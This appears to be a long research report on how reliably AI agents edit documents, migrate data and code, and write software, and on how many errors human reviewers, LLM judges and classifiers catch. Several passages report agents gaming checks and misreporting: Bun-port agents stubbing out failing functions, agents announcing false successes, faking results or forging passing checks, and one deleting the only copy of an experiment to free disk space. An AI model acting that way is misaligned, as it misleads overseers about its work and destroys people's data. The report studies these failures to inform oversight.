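The weaker models' errors were mostly deletions, while the best models' errors were mostly alterations. Counting the entries in the merged ledger would reveal a missing train ticket but not a wrong price.

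### Why two edits don't predict twenty

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but after 20, GPT 5 scored 48 and Kimi scored 64. If every round trip had preserved the same share of the document as the first, they would have scored 41 and 39.

Most round trips return the document almost intact, but a few lose 10 points or more at once, and those few account for about 80% of the total loss. In the first round trip, 15% of GPT 5's runs and 19% of Kimi's failed this way, so a short test would have slightly favoured GPT 5. After 20 edits, 72% of GPT 5's runs had failed this way at least once, compared with 61% of Kimi's.

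The first edit also starts from a sound document, but later edits inherit any errors from earlier ones. If one edit drops a category name from the ledger, the next split by category can't be right.

Longer documents made this worse. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, its score fell to 58.7.

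Half of the edits are reversals, which people rarely request, so the scores reflect how well content is preserved through repeated reorganisation more than performance in ordinary office use. In Microsoft's May 2026 follow-up post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers call the benchmark a stress test and say it doesn't measure whether users get what they want.

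### Does giving the model tools help?

In the main test, the model had to write out the whole document again for each edit, so it could make a mistake in any line it copied. An agent with tools could instead move the lines with a short program. Laban and colleagues tested this by letting four GPT models read and write files and run code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by 6 points on average and by 3 points for GPT 5.4.

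The researchers warn that their setup was basic and "not an optimized state-of-the-art agent system". The programmer Simon Willison criticised it in the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, arguing that a model that reads a file and writes it back is still copying the document, with an extra step, whereas current coding agents have commands that replace or insert a single passage. The models' behaviour partly supports him. GPT 4.1 made its edits by running code in only 10% of cases and GPT 5.4 in 45%, and otherwise they mostly wrote the files out. The experiment is good evidence that tools don't help a model that still retypes the document, but it provides little evidence about agents that edit in place.

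*PatchWrite* (2026) suggests that editing in place protects the rest of a document. It tested repairs to 24 AI-drafted manuscripts containing eight kinds of planted error. All the repaired files compiled into readable documents, whether the system patched a single line or rewrote more text than necessary, but only the one-line patches left the rest of the manuscript intact.

Patches carry a different risk when several people or agents share a file, because the text may change between when an agent reads it and when it saves its edit. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a 900-trial test of editing methods for shared documents. Each method that applied patches without further control saved more than 100 of the faults. Their own system saved none, because it commits an edit only if the result exactly matches the version it previewed. The researchers consider the comparison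 inconclusive because of one setup failure.

### Where the scores stand now

There appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since April 2026. Scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so current models would probably do better than the ones in the table, though how much better is unknown. Anyone who quotes the 25% figure should include its date.

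More recent tests cover single edits or short groups of edits and let agents use their normal tools. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight agents 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, such as making a word bold or inserting a chart and labelling it. A program opened each finished document in Word and checked the requested change and nearby features that should have stayed the same. Three people did the same tasks.

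| | One edit (546 tasks) | Several edits (96 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 67.6% | 61.5% | 66.7% |
| Average of three people | 85.2% | 69.4% | 82.8% |

The best agent therefore did slightly better than the people overall and much better on tasks with several edits. Some of the failures would be hard to see on the page. In one example, an agent typed bullet characters in front of each line instead of creating a list. The page looked right, but Word would not treat the lines as a list when someone edited them later.

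Park and colleagues' results can't be compared directly with those of DELEGATE-52, because their small documents contained only what each task required, which left less to damage, and their checks covered selected features rather than the whole file. *WordInferBench* (2026) is stricter about damage. It scores the requested change separately from the preservation of everything else, and a document fails on preservation if the program finds any difference in the other content it compares. In *DocOps* (2026), a set of 210 document tasks published in July, agents' scores fell substantially as tasks grew longer and required them to preserve more of a file's internal structure.

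### What a migration can lose while every test passes

A migration moves data or code to a new system that should behave like the old one. The usual tests try a few typical cases, and those are the cases most likely to survive the move. The wholesaler from the first example could lose any of the following while its tests passed:

| What is lost | Example | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
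| Rows | The new table lacks 312 customers | Count the rows in both tables |
| Types | Tax number 00417 becomes the number 417 | Compare the values, or a checksum of the column |
| Encodings | Müller becomes MÃ¼ller | Compare the text after exporting both tables in one encoding |
| Ordering | The old report listed the newest invoice first; the new one follows no fixed order | Run the same report on both systems and compare the rows in order |
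| Permissions | Warehouse staff can now see customers' credit limits | Try the same actions from each kind of account |
| Rare branches | A surcharge on orders above $100,000 has disappeared | Put old orders, including unusual ones, through both systems |

Row counts are easy to compare, but they miss errors that cancel out. If a firm's migration script drops 312 customers and copies another 312 twice, the old and new tables both have 48,210 rows. A checksum, a short number calculated from the data, would almost certainly differ between the two tables. But it would also differ if the firm had deliberately changed how it stores phone numbers, so someone has to convert both tables to the same format before comparing checksums.

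In a better version of the row count, the script assigns each source row to the new table or to a list of rejected rows, and the two groups must add up to the source total (47,898 + 312 = 48,210). The firm can then see which customers are missing and decide what to do about them.

### How well agents migrate data

Few studies have measured how well agents migrate live business data. In the closest experiment, reported in *Schemas That Hold*, Rankothge and Hodgkins (2026) had a general-purpose coding agent load folders of scientific tables into a database 25 times. The agent preserved every value it loaded, but only 17 of the 25 databases enforced keys and links, the rules that stop duplicate records and references to records that don't exist. The other eight could later accept bad data without anyone noticing. The agent also stored a planted conflicting label as if it were valid, and in one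 run it reported success after loading nothing.

One false success in 25 runs is a rate of 4%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1% to 20%. Rankothge and Hodgkins built a pipeline for the same job in which language models propose the database structure, and fixed programs test the proposals and account for every row. A person approves the structure and the load. The pipeline loaded or set aside all 45.4 million values, and none of the planted data errors passed silently.

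Restructuring the data gives an agent more ways to lose it. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) describes agents moving data from SQLite, which stores tables, to MongoDB, which stores nested documents. When designing the new structure, an agent may overlook some columns of a wide table, or decide that a whole table is obsolete and leave it out. Counting rows in the remaining tables would not reveal either omission. The benchmark's validation script therefore looks for the likely destination of every source column and flags any value it can't find. A reviewer then has to decide which flagged values were really lost, because a renamed or converted value can look like a missing one.

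### Running the old and new systems side by side

The strongest check on migrated code is often to run the old and new systems on the same inputs and compare their outputs. The old system's outputs serve as the right answers, so nobody has to write them in advance. For example, a wholesaler that has migrated its billing program could run last year's orders through both versions and investigate every invoice that differs.

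*DataSpace* (2026), which compares query results after converting a database, keeps duplicate rows in the comparison and checks their order only when the query specifies one. If duplicates were dropped, a customer billed twice could look the same as a customer billed once, and checking the order every time would produce harmless mismatches that make real errors hard to find. During the trial, the new system must also run without sending invoices or taking payments. A perfect match covers only the inputs tested, and it means the new system repeats any mistakes the old one made on them.

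*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) shows how much such a comparison can add to an agent's own verdict. It checked 216 pieces of code from a migration against a real Oracle database, before and after a series of changes to the migration system:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces the agent accepted | 93 | 114 |
| Accepted pieces that were wrong or could not be verified | 9 | 25 |
| Share of accepted pieces | 9.7% | 21.9% |

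By the agent's count, the changes produced 21 more successes. Excluding the doubtful pieces, successes rose by five, from 84 to 89. Most of the additional doubtful pieces could not run before the changes, so fixing one obstacle had exposed errors it had hidden. The 21.9% is an upper limit on the residual error rate, since some of the unverifiable pieces may be right.

The incorrect pieces of migrated code included a bulk update that changed a row Oracle would have left unchanged. Another piece called the wrong procedure and finished without the error Oracle would have raised. Both mistakes are easy to miss when reading the new code, which may look sensible on its own.

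Scores based on resemblance to known answers need similar caution. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested agents that move code from the Oracle database system to PostgreSQL. A program that just copied the nearest training example scored higher than every system that used a language model. Migration code is repetitive, so copying may often be the right approach, but a high score on such a test is weak evidence that an agent can handle a case unlike the examples.

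### The Bun port

The best-documented large code migration by agents is that of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, mainly to prevent memory errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he is not a neutral witness, but his detailed account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), lists faults as well as successes.

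Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days. At least two other copies checked each change for mistakes. They saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

When Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They sometimes added long comments to justify such workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped making them within hours.

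Bun had the unusual advantage that the same tests could check both versions, because they are written in TypeScript and run Bun from outside. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Sumner merged the port on May 14, after the whole suite had passed on six platforms. On Debian Linux, one of the six, the suite ran 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and says that nobody skipped or deleted any.

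By July 8, eight weeks later, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and no longer did. Sumner explains four:

| What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| Live reloading broke for some web projects that use React | A debugging check contained a step the program needed, and Rust removes such checks from release versions |
| Reading certain text crashed Bun | The old code ignored a leftover byte at the end, while the new code stopped |
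| Some large projects crashed Bun | The agents had left a placeholder of 64 where the old code used up to 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000 |
| The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | The new code processed colour markers after inserting the name instead of before |

Most of the 19 came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, so a reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily approve it. Running both versions on a text with an odd number of bytes would have exposed the second fault, but the tests evidently included no such text.

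A comment in the code disclosed the third fault, describing the number as a placeholder that someone would replace in a later phase. Nobody replaced it, and the comment was easy to miss among roughly a million new lines. The crash also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of its memory without reporting an error, whereas Rust stopped the program.

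Sumner doesn't say who found each regression, though he notes that real projects hit the file-name limit. All four produced something a user could see. An error that gave a wrong result with no visible sign would be less likely to appear on the list, so the port may have introduced more errors than the 19 discovered.

The new Bun has at least been widely used. Claude Code has run on it since June 17, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found Bun's version number 1.4.0, which the Bun team had not yet formally released, in his own copy of Claude Code. That supports the claim that the port was in use, but Claude Code probably uses only some of Bun's features. Since the merge, the team has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times on automatically generated input, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

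Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release, some of them through work done after the port. For a user choosing between the two versions, those fixes may matter more than the 19 regressions.

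## Experiments on what human reviewers catch

Most of the tests so far graded AI work before anyone had reviewed it. In practice, a person usually looks at the work before using it and may catch some of the errors. The oldest evidence on how many errors people catch predates language models and comes from human-built spreadsheets in which researchers planted errors.

### Spreadsheets made by people

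*An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta et al., 1993) tested whether expertise helps people find simple, conspicuous errors. *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel et al., 1996) compared how well people find errors on paper and on screen. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) compared people working alone with groups of three.

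| Year | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 30 accountants and 30 MBA students | Up to two in each of six small spreadsheets | About 55% |
| 1996 | 113 MBA students | Eight on a single page | About 50% |
| 1999, alone | 60 undergraduates | Eight | 63% |
| 1999, in groups | The same students in 20 groups of three | The same eight | 83% |

Everyone in these experiments was looking for errors. Panko took steps to stop his students from rushing, but they were still overconfident about their results when they worked alone. Expertise made little difference. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports that the accountants in the 1993 experiment found slightly more errors than the students, and that experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones. In the 1996 experiment, people who read on paper found more errors than people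 who read on a screen, but took longer.

The groups in Panko's experiment found no new errors. They only pooled what their members had already found, and one group lost an error in the process. If all the errors had been equally easy to find and the students had searched independently, three people who each found 63% would together have found 95%. The groups found 83% because some errors were hard for everyone, which is also why the two-reviewer estimate described earlier tends to be too low. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) reached a similar figure, 81%, by combining the results of every possible trio of students who had worked alone. A firm could therefore combine separate lists from three reviewers without having them meet.

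*Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that Panko's students were worse at finding errors in cells with longer formulas. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* also cites data from the psychologist James Reason showing that people have trouble noticing omissions. AI-made workbooks may be even harder to check, because many of the errors in the financial workbooks described earlier came from misread instructions and would not be visible in a formula.

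### Analyses and letters drafted by AI

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in eight data analyses by Llama 3.1, a model now well out of date. The participants read a plain account of the method and results but did not see the code. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus worth 75% of the base pay.

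Participants found no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some flaws that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed. Most participants did not notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, though seeing this takes no statistical training. Nobody named the variables that another analysis should have included. Participants also raised false alarms. For example, one manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

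These results don't give an overall detection rate, because Virk and Liu counted only the flaws that they or the participants spotted, and there may have been others. The sample was also very small.

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 doctors did not properly address each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, which implies a group of about 20. The doctors sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. In the other misses, the doctor must have edited the draft but left the error in, so edits are poor evidence that someone has checked a document. Three quarters of the doctors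 considered the drafts safe.

### Automation bias

The doctors might have missed the same errors in a colleague's drafts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Researchers measure it by comparing people's judgements when the recommendation is right with their judgements when it is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

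| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped far more here than in the spreadsheet experiments, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. Part of the drop occurred because correct suggestions had raised accuracy, so it overstates the harm from wrong suggestions compared with working unaided. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below its baseline.

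Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions containing serious errors that the researchers had inserted. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

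*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent and confident writing makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites an experiment on stated confidence, in which explanations that matched a model's internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's real accuracy.

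### What a human in the loop is worth

The value of having "a human in the loop", a common defense of delegating work to AI, depends on what share of errors the human catches. In the earlier example, 20% of an agent's deliverables were faulty. Suppose each faulty one contains a single error, and the reviewer rejects every deliverable in which they find one. If the reviewer finds 63% of errors, like Panko's students, 8.5% of the deliverables that pass review are still faulty. If the reviewer finds a third, like the doctors, 14.3% are. Both reviewers reduce the error rate, but neither makes the work safe to use without further checks.

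Review is less likely to catch everything when the work contains several errors. If the reviewer's chance of finding each error is independent of the others, the chance of finding all of them is:

| Errors in the work | Reviewer finds 33% of errors | Reviewer finds 63% | Reviewers find 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 10% | 39% |

If a deliverable contains five errors, a reviewer who catches 63% of errors has less than a 1% chance of missing all of them, so she will almost certainly learn that something is wrong. If she corrects the three or so errors she finds and accepts the rest, about two will remain on average. It would be safer to treat the first few errors as a sign that the whole deliverable may be unreliable, and have it redone or checked another way.

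### When checking costs as much as the work

*Sarbanes-Oxley* reports that Panko's students took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 different formulas. At that pace, a workbook with 400 would take one person 15 hours and three people a total of 45 hours. By comparison, an experienced modeller would need an estimated 33 hours to build the largest workbook in the financial tests described earlier. Professionals may be quicker, but *Thinking is Bad* (2008) warns that faster inspection finds fewer errors. It also recommends limiting each inspection to about two hours.

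In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that the time an AI tool saves means little without a count of the extra errors it lets through. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. It saves time overall only if each of those errors takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later (18 / 0.03).

Lijo also derives how long a reviewer should spend on a draft. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, and κ the average time it takes to find one. The chance of having found an error after V minutes is assumed to be 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each additional minute is less productive than the last. Repairing an error at this stage costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. Another minute of checking stops being worthwhile once the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has fallen to κ / (c − R). The best checking time is therefore

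V = κ × ln(q(c − R) / κ)

or zero if q is already below that threshold. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is 0.85%. A reviewer should spend about 16 minutes on a draft from an agent that errs 20% of the time, and about 4 minutes if the agent errs 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. On these assumptions, a better agent makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is good enough to go unchecked.

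A reviewer who believes that the agent with a 20% error rate errs only 2% of the time will save about 12 minutes per draft, but 8.5% of the drafts will go out with an error. Measuring only the reviewer's time would show a gain, even though the total time, including later repairs, rises by 33.5 minutes per draft.

The formula assumes that a reviewer who looks long enough will find any error. Panko's groups went through the whole spreadsheet a second time and found nothing new, so more time may help very little with some errors. Those errors need a different kind of check, such as comparing row counts.

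Review limits how much time even a very good agent can save. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. When OpenAI announced it, the company described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. But once an expert had reviewed every output and redone the failures, GPT-5, a 2025 model, made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. If every output had been right, review time would still have limited the speedup to 3.6 times.

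AI drafts may not save time on short pieces of writing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study comparing AI-drafted replies to patients with real ones. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

### Do sources, formulas and step-by-step accounts help?

Reviewers might do better if the agent gave them more to check against. Blanchard and colleagues find some support for this in the experiments they review, where people relied less on wrong answers that cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. But explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Unlike sources, an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

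*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared how people judged AI-generated answers using the source document alone, passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both saved time and left people confident in their verdicts, but the explanations made them worse at detecting wrong answers. The researchers suggest that for more complex questions, using the whole document may be more accurate than using either aid.

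The evidence on formulas is weaker. In the 1996 experiment, people who could see the formulas found no more errors than people who saw only the numbers. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested a more active kind of review with 16 people. Each person used two agents. One paused after every step to explain it and show the formula, and the other delivered a finished spreadsheet with a summary. An average of 2.12 problems came to light per session with the step-by-step agent and 1.75 with the other, but this count included problems that the tool itself flagged. People completed about the same share of the task with either agent (53% and 50%).

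Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in the work as it happens. Participants gave more detailed explanations of what the step-by-step agent had done, so they seem to have understood it better. But they also trusted it more, and one said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking it. Task success was about the same, so the greater trust is a doubtful improvement, although a study of 16 people is too small to rule out a useful benefit.

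Virk and Liu's second survey, of 18 people, also had mixed results. When the AI's account was divided into clear steps, 8 of 9 people noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. When the account also listed two alternatives for each step, only 4 of 9 noticed, possibly because the alternatives were too technical. On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws.

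General warnings seem to do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, improving their detection of errors in three kinds of task. A note that an agent often confuses cash balances with cash movements would therefore probably help a reviewer more than a reminder that AI can make mistakes.

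None of these aids helps reviewers much in catching omissions, such as the wholesaler's missing customers, because a list of claims and sources covers only what the agent included.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Detection rates in everyday work are probably lower than the ones above. The spreadsheet reviewers and Virk and Liu's participants knew that they were looking for errors, while people in ordinary work are trying to finish a task. Blanchard and colleagues note that people seldom stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that every study since the 1980s has found detailed spreadsheet inspection to be rare. Deadlines also shorten the inspections that do happen.

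The experiments also gave reviewers far more errors than they would find in good work, such as eight on one page or 12 wrong suggestions out of 40. Someone who has approved 50 sound reports in a row may look less carefully at the next. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI diagramming tool that erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. The experiment measured how much people used the tool, not how carefully they checked its output, but it suggests that people adjust to the errors they notice, which they can't do when errors are silent.

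In other ways, review is harder in the laboratory than at work. A sales manager checking her own firm's figures knows roughly what they should be, and she can ask a colleague or try the result out. Virk and Liu accept that their participants might have found more errors in their usual surroundings.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a field study of a company under a mandate to double output, found no clear sign that lax review was letting bad code through. Developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new-feature change 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than spending more of their time on repairs. The researchers call this result only suggestive. It also covers only bugs that the same developer set out to fix within two weeks, so it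 misses errors that nobody had noticed by then.

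## Experiments on what automatic checks catch

People miss many errors in AI work and rarely have time to check all of it. A program can check every deliverable, but how much it catches depends on the evidence it uses, which may be the agent's own account, test results, or the files and databases the agent left behind.

### False successes in customer service

Advani tested automatic checks on 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers' requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A program determines whether a run succeeded by comparing the final state of the system with the correct one.

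The agents failed 1,730 of the runs. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

| Type of service | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failed runs | As a share of all runs |
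|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

If the agents also announced success in the 8,146 runs that did succeed, about 7% of the success announcements customers received were false.

Telecom may have a low rate because its simulated customer can check the state of the service independently, whereas airline and retail customers can rely only on what the agent tells them. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such setting in the benchmark and produced just 15 false successes.

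The rate also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate personal apps such as email and payments. These agents can record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Two of the four agent designs never recorded a failure, so Advani left them out, along with runs that ended without a recorded status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agents had marked 1,425 (75.8%) as successes. The underlying models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

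### Why confident messages mislead LLM judges

Advani then asked LLM judges to find the false successes and measured their performance by AUROC. This is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

Five judge models read the customer-service runs under several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65. Telling them to work through a list of criteria didn't help much, and neither did giving them the benchmark's own description of what the agent should have done. On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54.

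The judges relied heavily on the agent's tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs where the agent confidently claimed success as 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs where it admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Every false success in this data includes a claim of success by definition, so the claim can't help a judge tell false successes from real ones, although a message such as "your refund has been processed" is usually true and is therefore reasonable evidence in general. In AppWorld, where there was no closing message, the judges seem to have treated a long series of actions as a sign of completed work.

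### Classifiers that look for patterns

Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers on the words and two-word phrases in runs with known outcomes, and the classifiers scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks they had not seen. In AppWorld, a classifier trained on sequences of actions scored 0.95. One warning sign was that an agent repeatedly looked up payments or other records, changed nothing, and then reported success.

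The 0.95 in AppWorld is less useful than it looks because the classifier had to separate false successes from failures the agent reported, and the agent's own status already does that. A recipient needs to tell false successes from real ones, which only the customer-service experiment tested.

In customer service, the classifier caught 72% of false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs. Of 1,000 runs that appear successful, about 70 would be false successes. People who checked the 100 flagged runs would find about 50 of these, and the other 50 or so flags would be false alarms. About 2% of the 900 unflagged runs would still be false successes. The classifier can therefore help people choose which runs to check.

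Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes when flagging the same share of runs, but this comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage. About half of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC is a better measure for comparing the two because it doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes. The classifier scored 0.83 and the judge 0.65.

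A trained classifier may not work in a new setting because it learns the vocabulary of the old one, such as phrases about refunds and orders that are little help in judging flight changes. When Advani trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. To label those examples, a firm would first have to find out which of its runs really succeeded, for instance through an audit. Changing the model mattered less, and AUROC averaged 0.91 on model families absent from the classifier's training data.

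### Mistakes that tests brought to light

An agent that can run tests doesn't have to rely on its own judgement. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 long runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators located the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent ever acknowledged it in its later reasoning.

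In 76% of software engineering cases, the agents reasoned without noticing the mistake, yet they still solved the task 72% of the time. A failing test or an error message often exposed the mistake, and a passing test confirmed the repair. In computer-use tasks, agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each kind of work provides. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers present the contrast as evidence of the direction of the difference, not its precise size.

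Some agents faked their results by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended, science-style tasks where no automatic check would expose them.

An agent could also pass the outcome check while causing damage elsewhere. In one run that counted as solved, the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The check didn't detect this because it covered only the project the agent had been asked to build.

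Rahman and colleagues also tested six judges, most of them newer than Advani's, on whether a run contained a mistake. The error rates below, for two of the judges, follow from the published results:

| Judge | Type of work | Runs with a mistake that it flagged | Sound runs that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Software engineering | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software engineering | 32% | 17% |
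| GPT-5.5 | Computer use | 98% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 92% | 51% |

A firm that used GPT-5.5 in this way would catch most faulty software work but would also have to recheck more than half of the sound work. Opus 4.6 would miss 68% of the faulty software work. Stronger models have come out since, and these judges could read only the record of the run.

Training helped here too. The researchers trained a small model on the annotated mistakes and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs.

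### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

In these software tasks, "solved" means that the code passed a set of tests, but wrong code can pass too. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.8's code passed all the hidden tests on 425 problems (85%). For each of those 425, a language model then tried to write an extra test that the developers' own fix would pass and Claude's code would fail. It succeeded for 134 (32%). The researchers describe this as about a quarter because they divide by all 500 problems.

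*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a program for building websites. A fix changed how Django escapes special characters but left out a related change needed in the code that processes web addresses. The tests all passed because they checked only the escaped text.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 agent-written changes that passed the original tests but failed stronger ones. It found that 47% contained logic errors and 35% were incomplete, typically because they handled the main case but overlooked unusual ones. However, for 53 of the 500 problems, some of the stronger tests required details specific to the developers' own fix, so a different but correct solution could fail. The 32% in *SWE-Proof* may include some harmless differences of this kind, although its search could also have missed real errors.

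Earlier estimates were much lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which an average of 7.8% of passing changes were wrong. The methods differ too much for the rise to show that agents' code has become worse.

Having an agent write a stricter check for its own code did not help it solve more problems in one experiment. Ma and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 to write a formal specification, a mathematically precise statement of what the code must do, and then to prove that its code met it. The share of problems solved stayed at about 85%, but rose to about 95% when the researchers supplied a correct specification. Only 56% of the agent's own specifications passed an audit by other language models. Those that failed usually left out part of the required behaviour. An agent that overlooks a requirement when writing the specification can prove that its code meets that specification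 and still deliver incomplete work.

The tests that accompany a change can also miss whether it achieved its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined accepted changes that coding agents had made to speed up programs. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they could confirm that the program still worked but not that it had become faster. When the researchers measured 30 of the accepted changes, 9 produced no significant gain or made performance worse.

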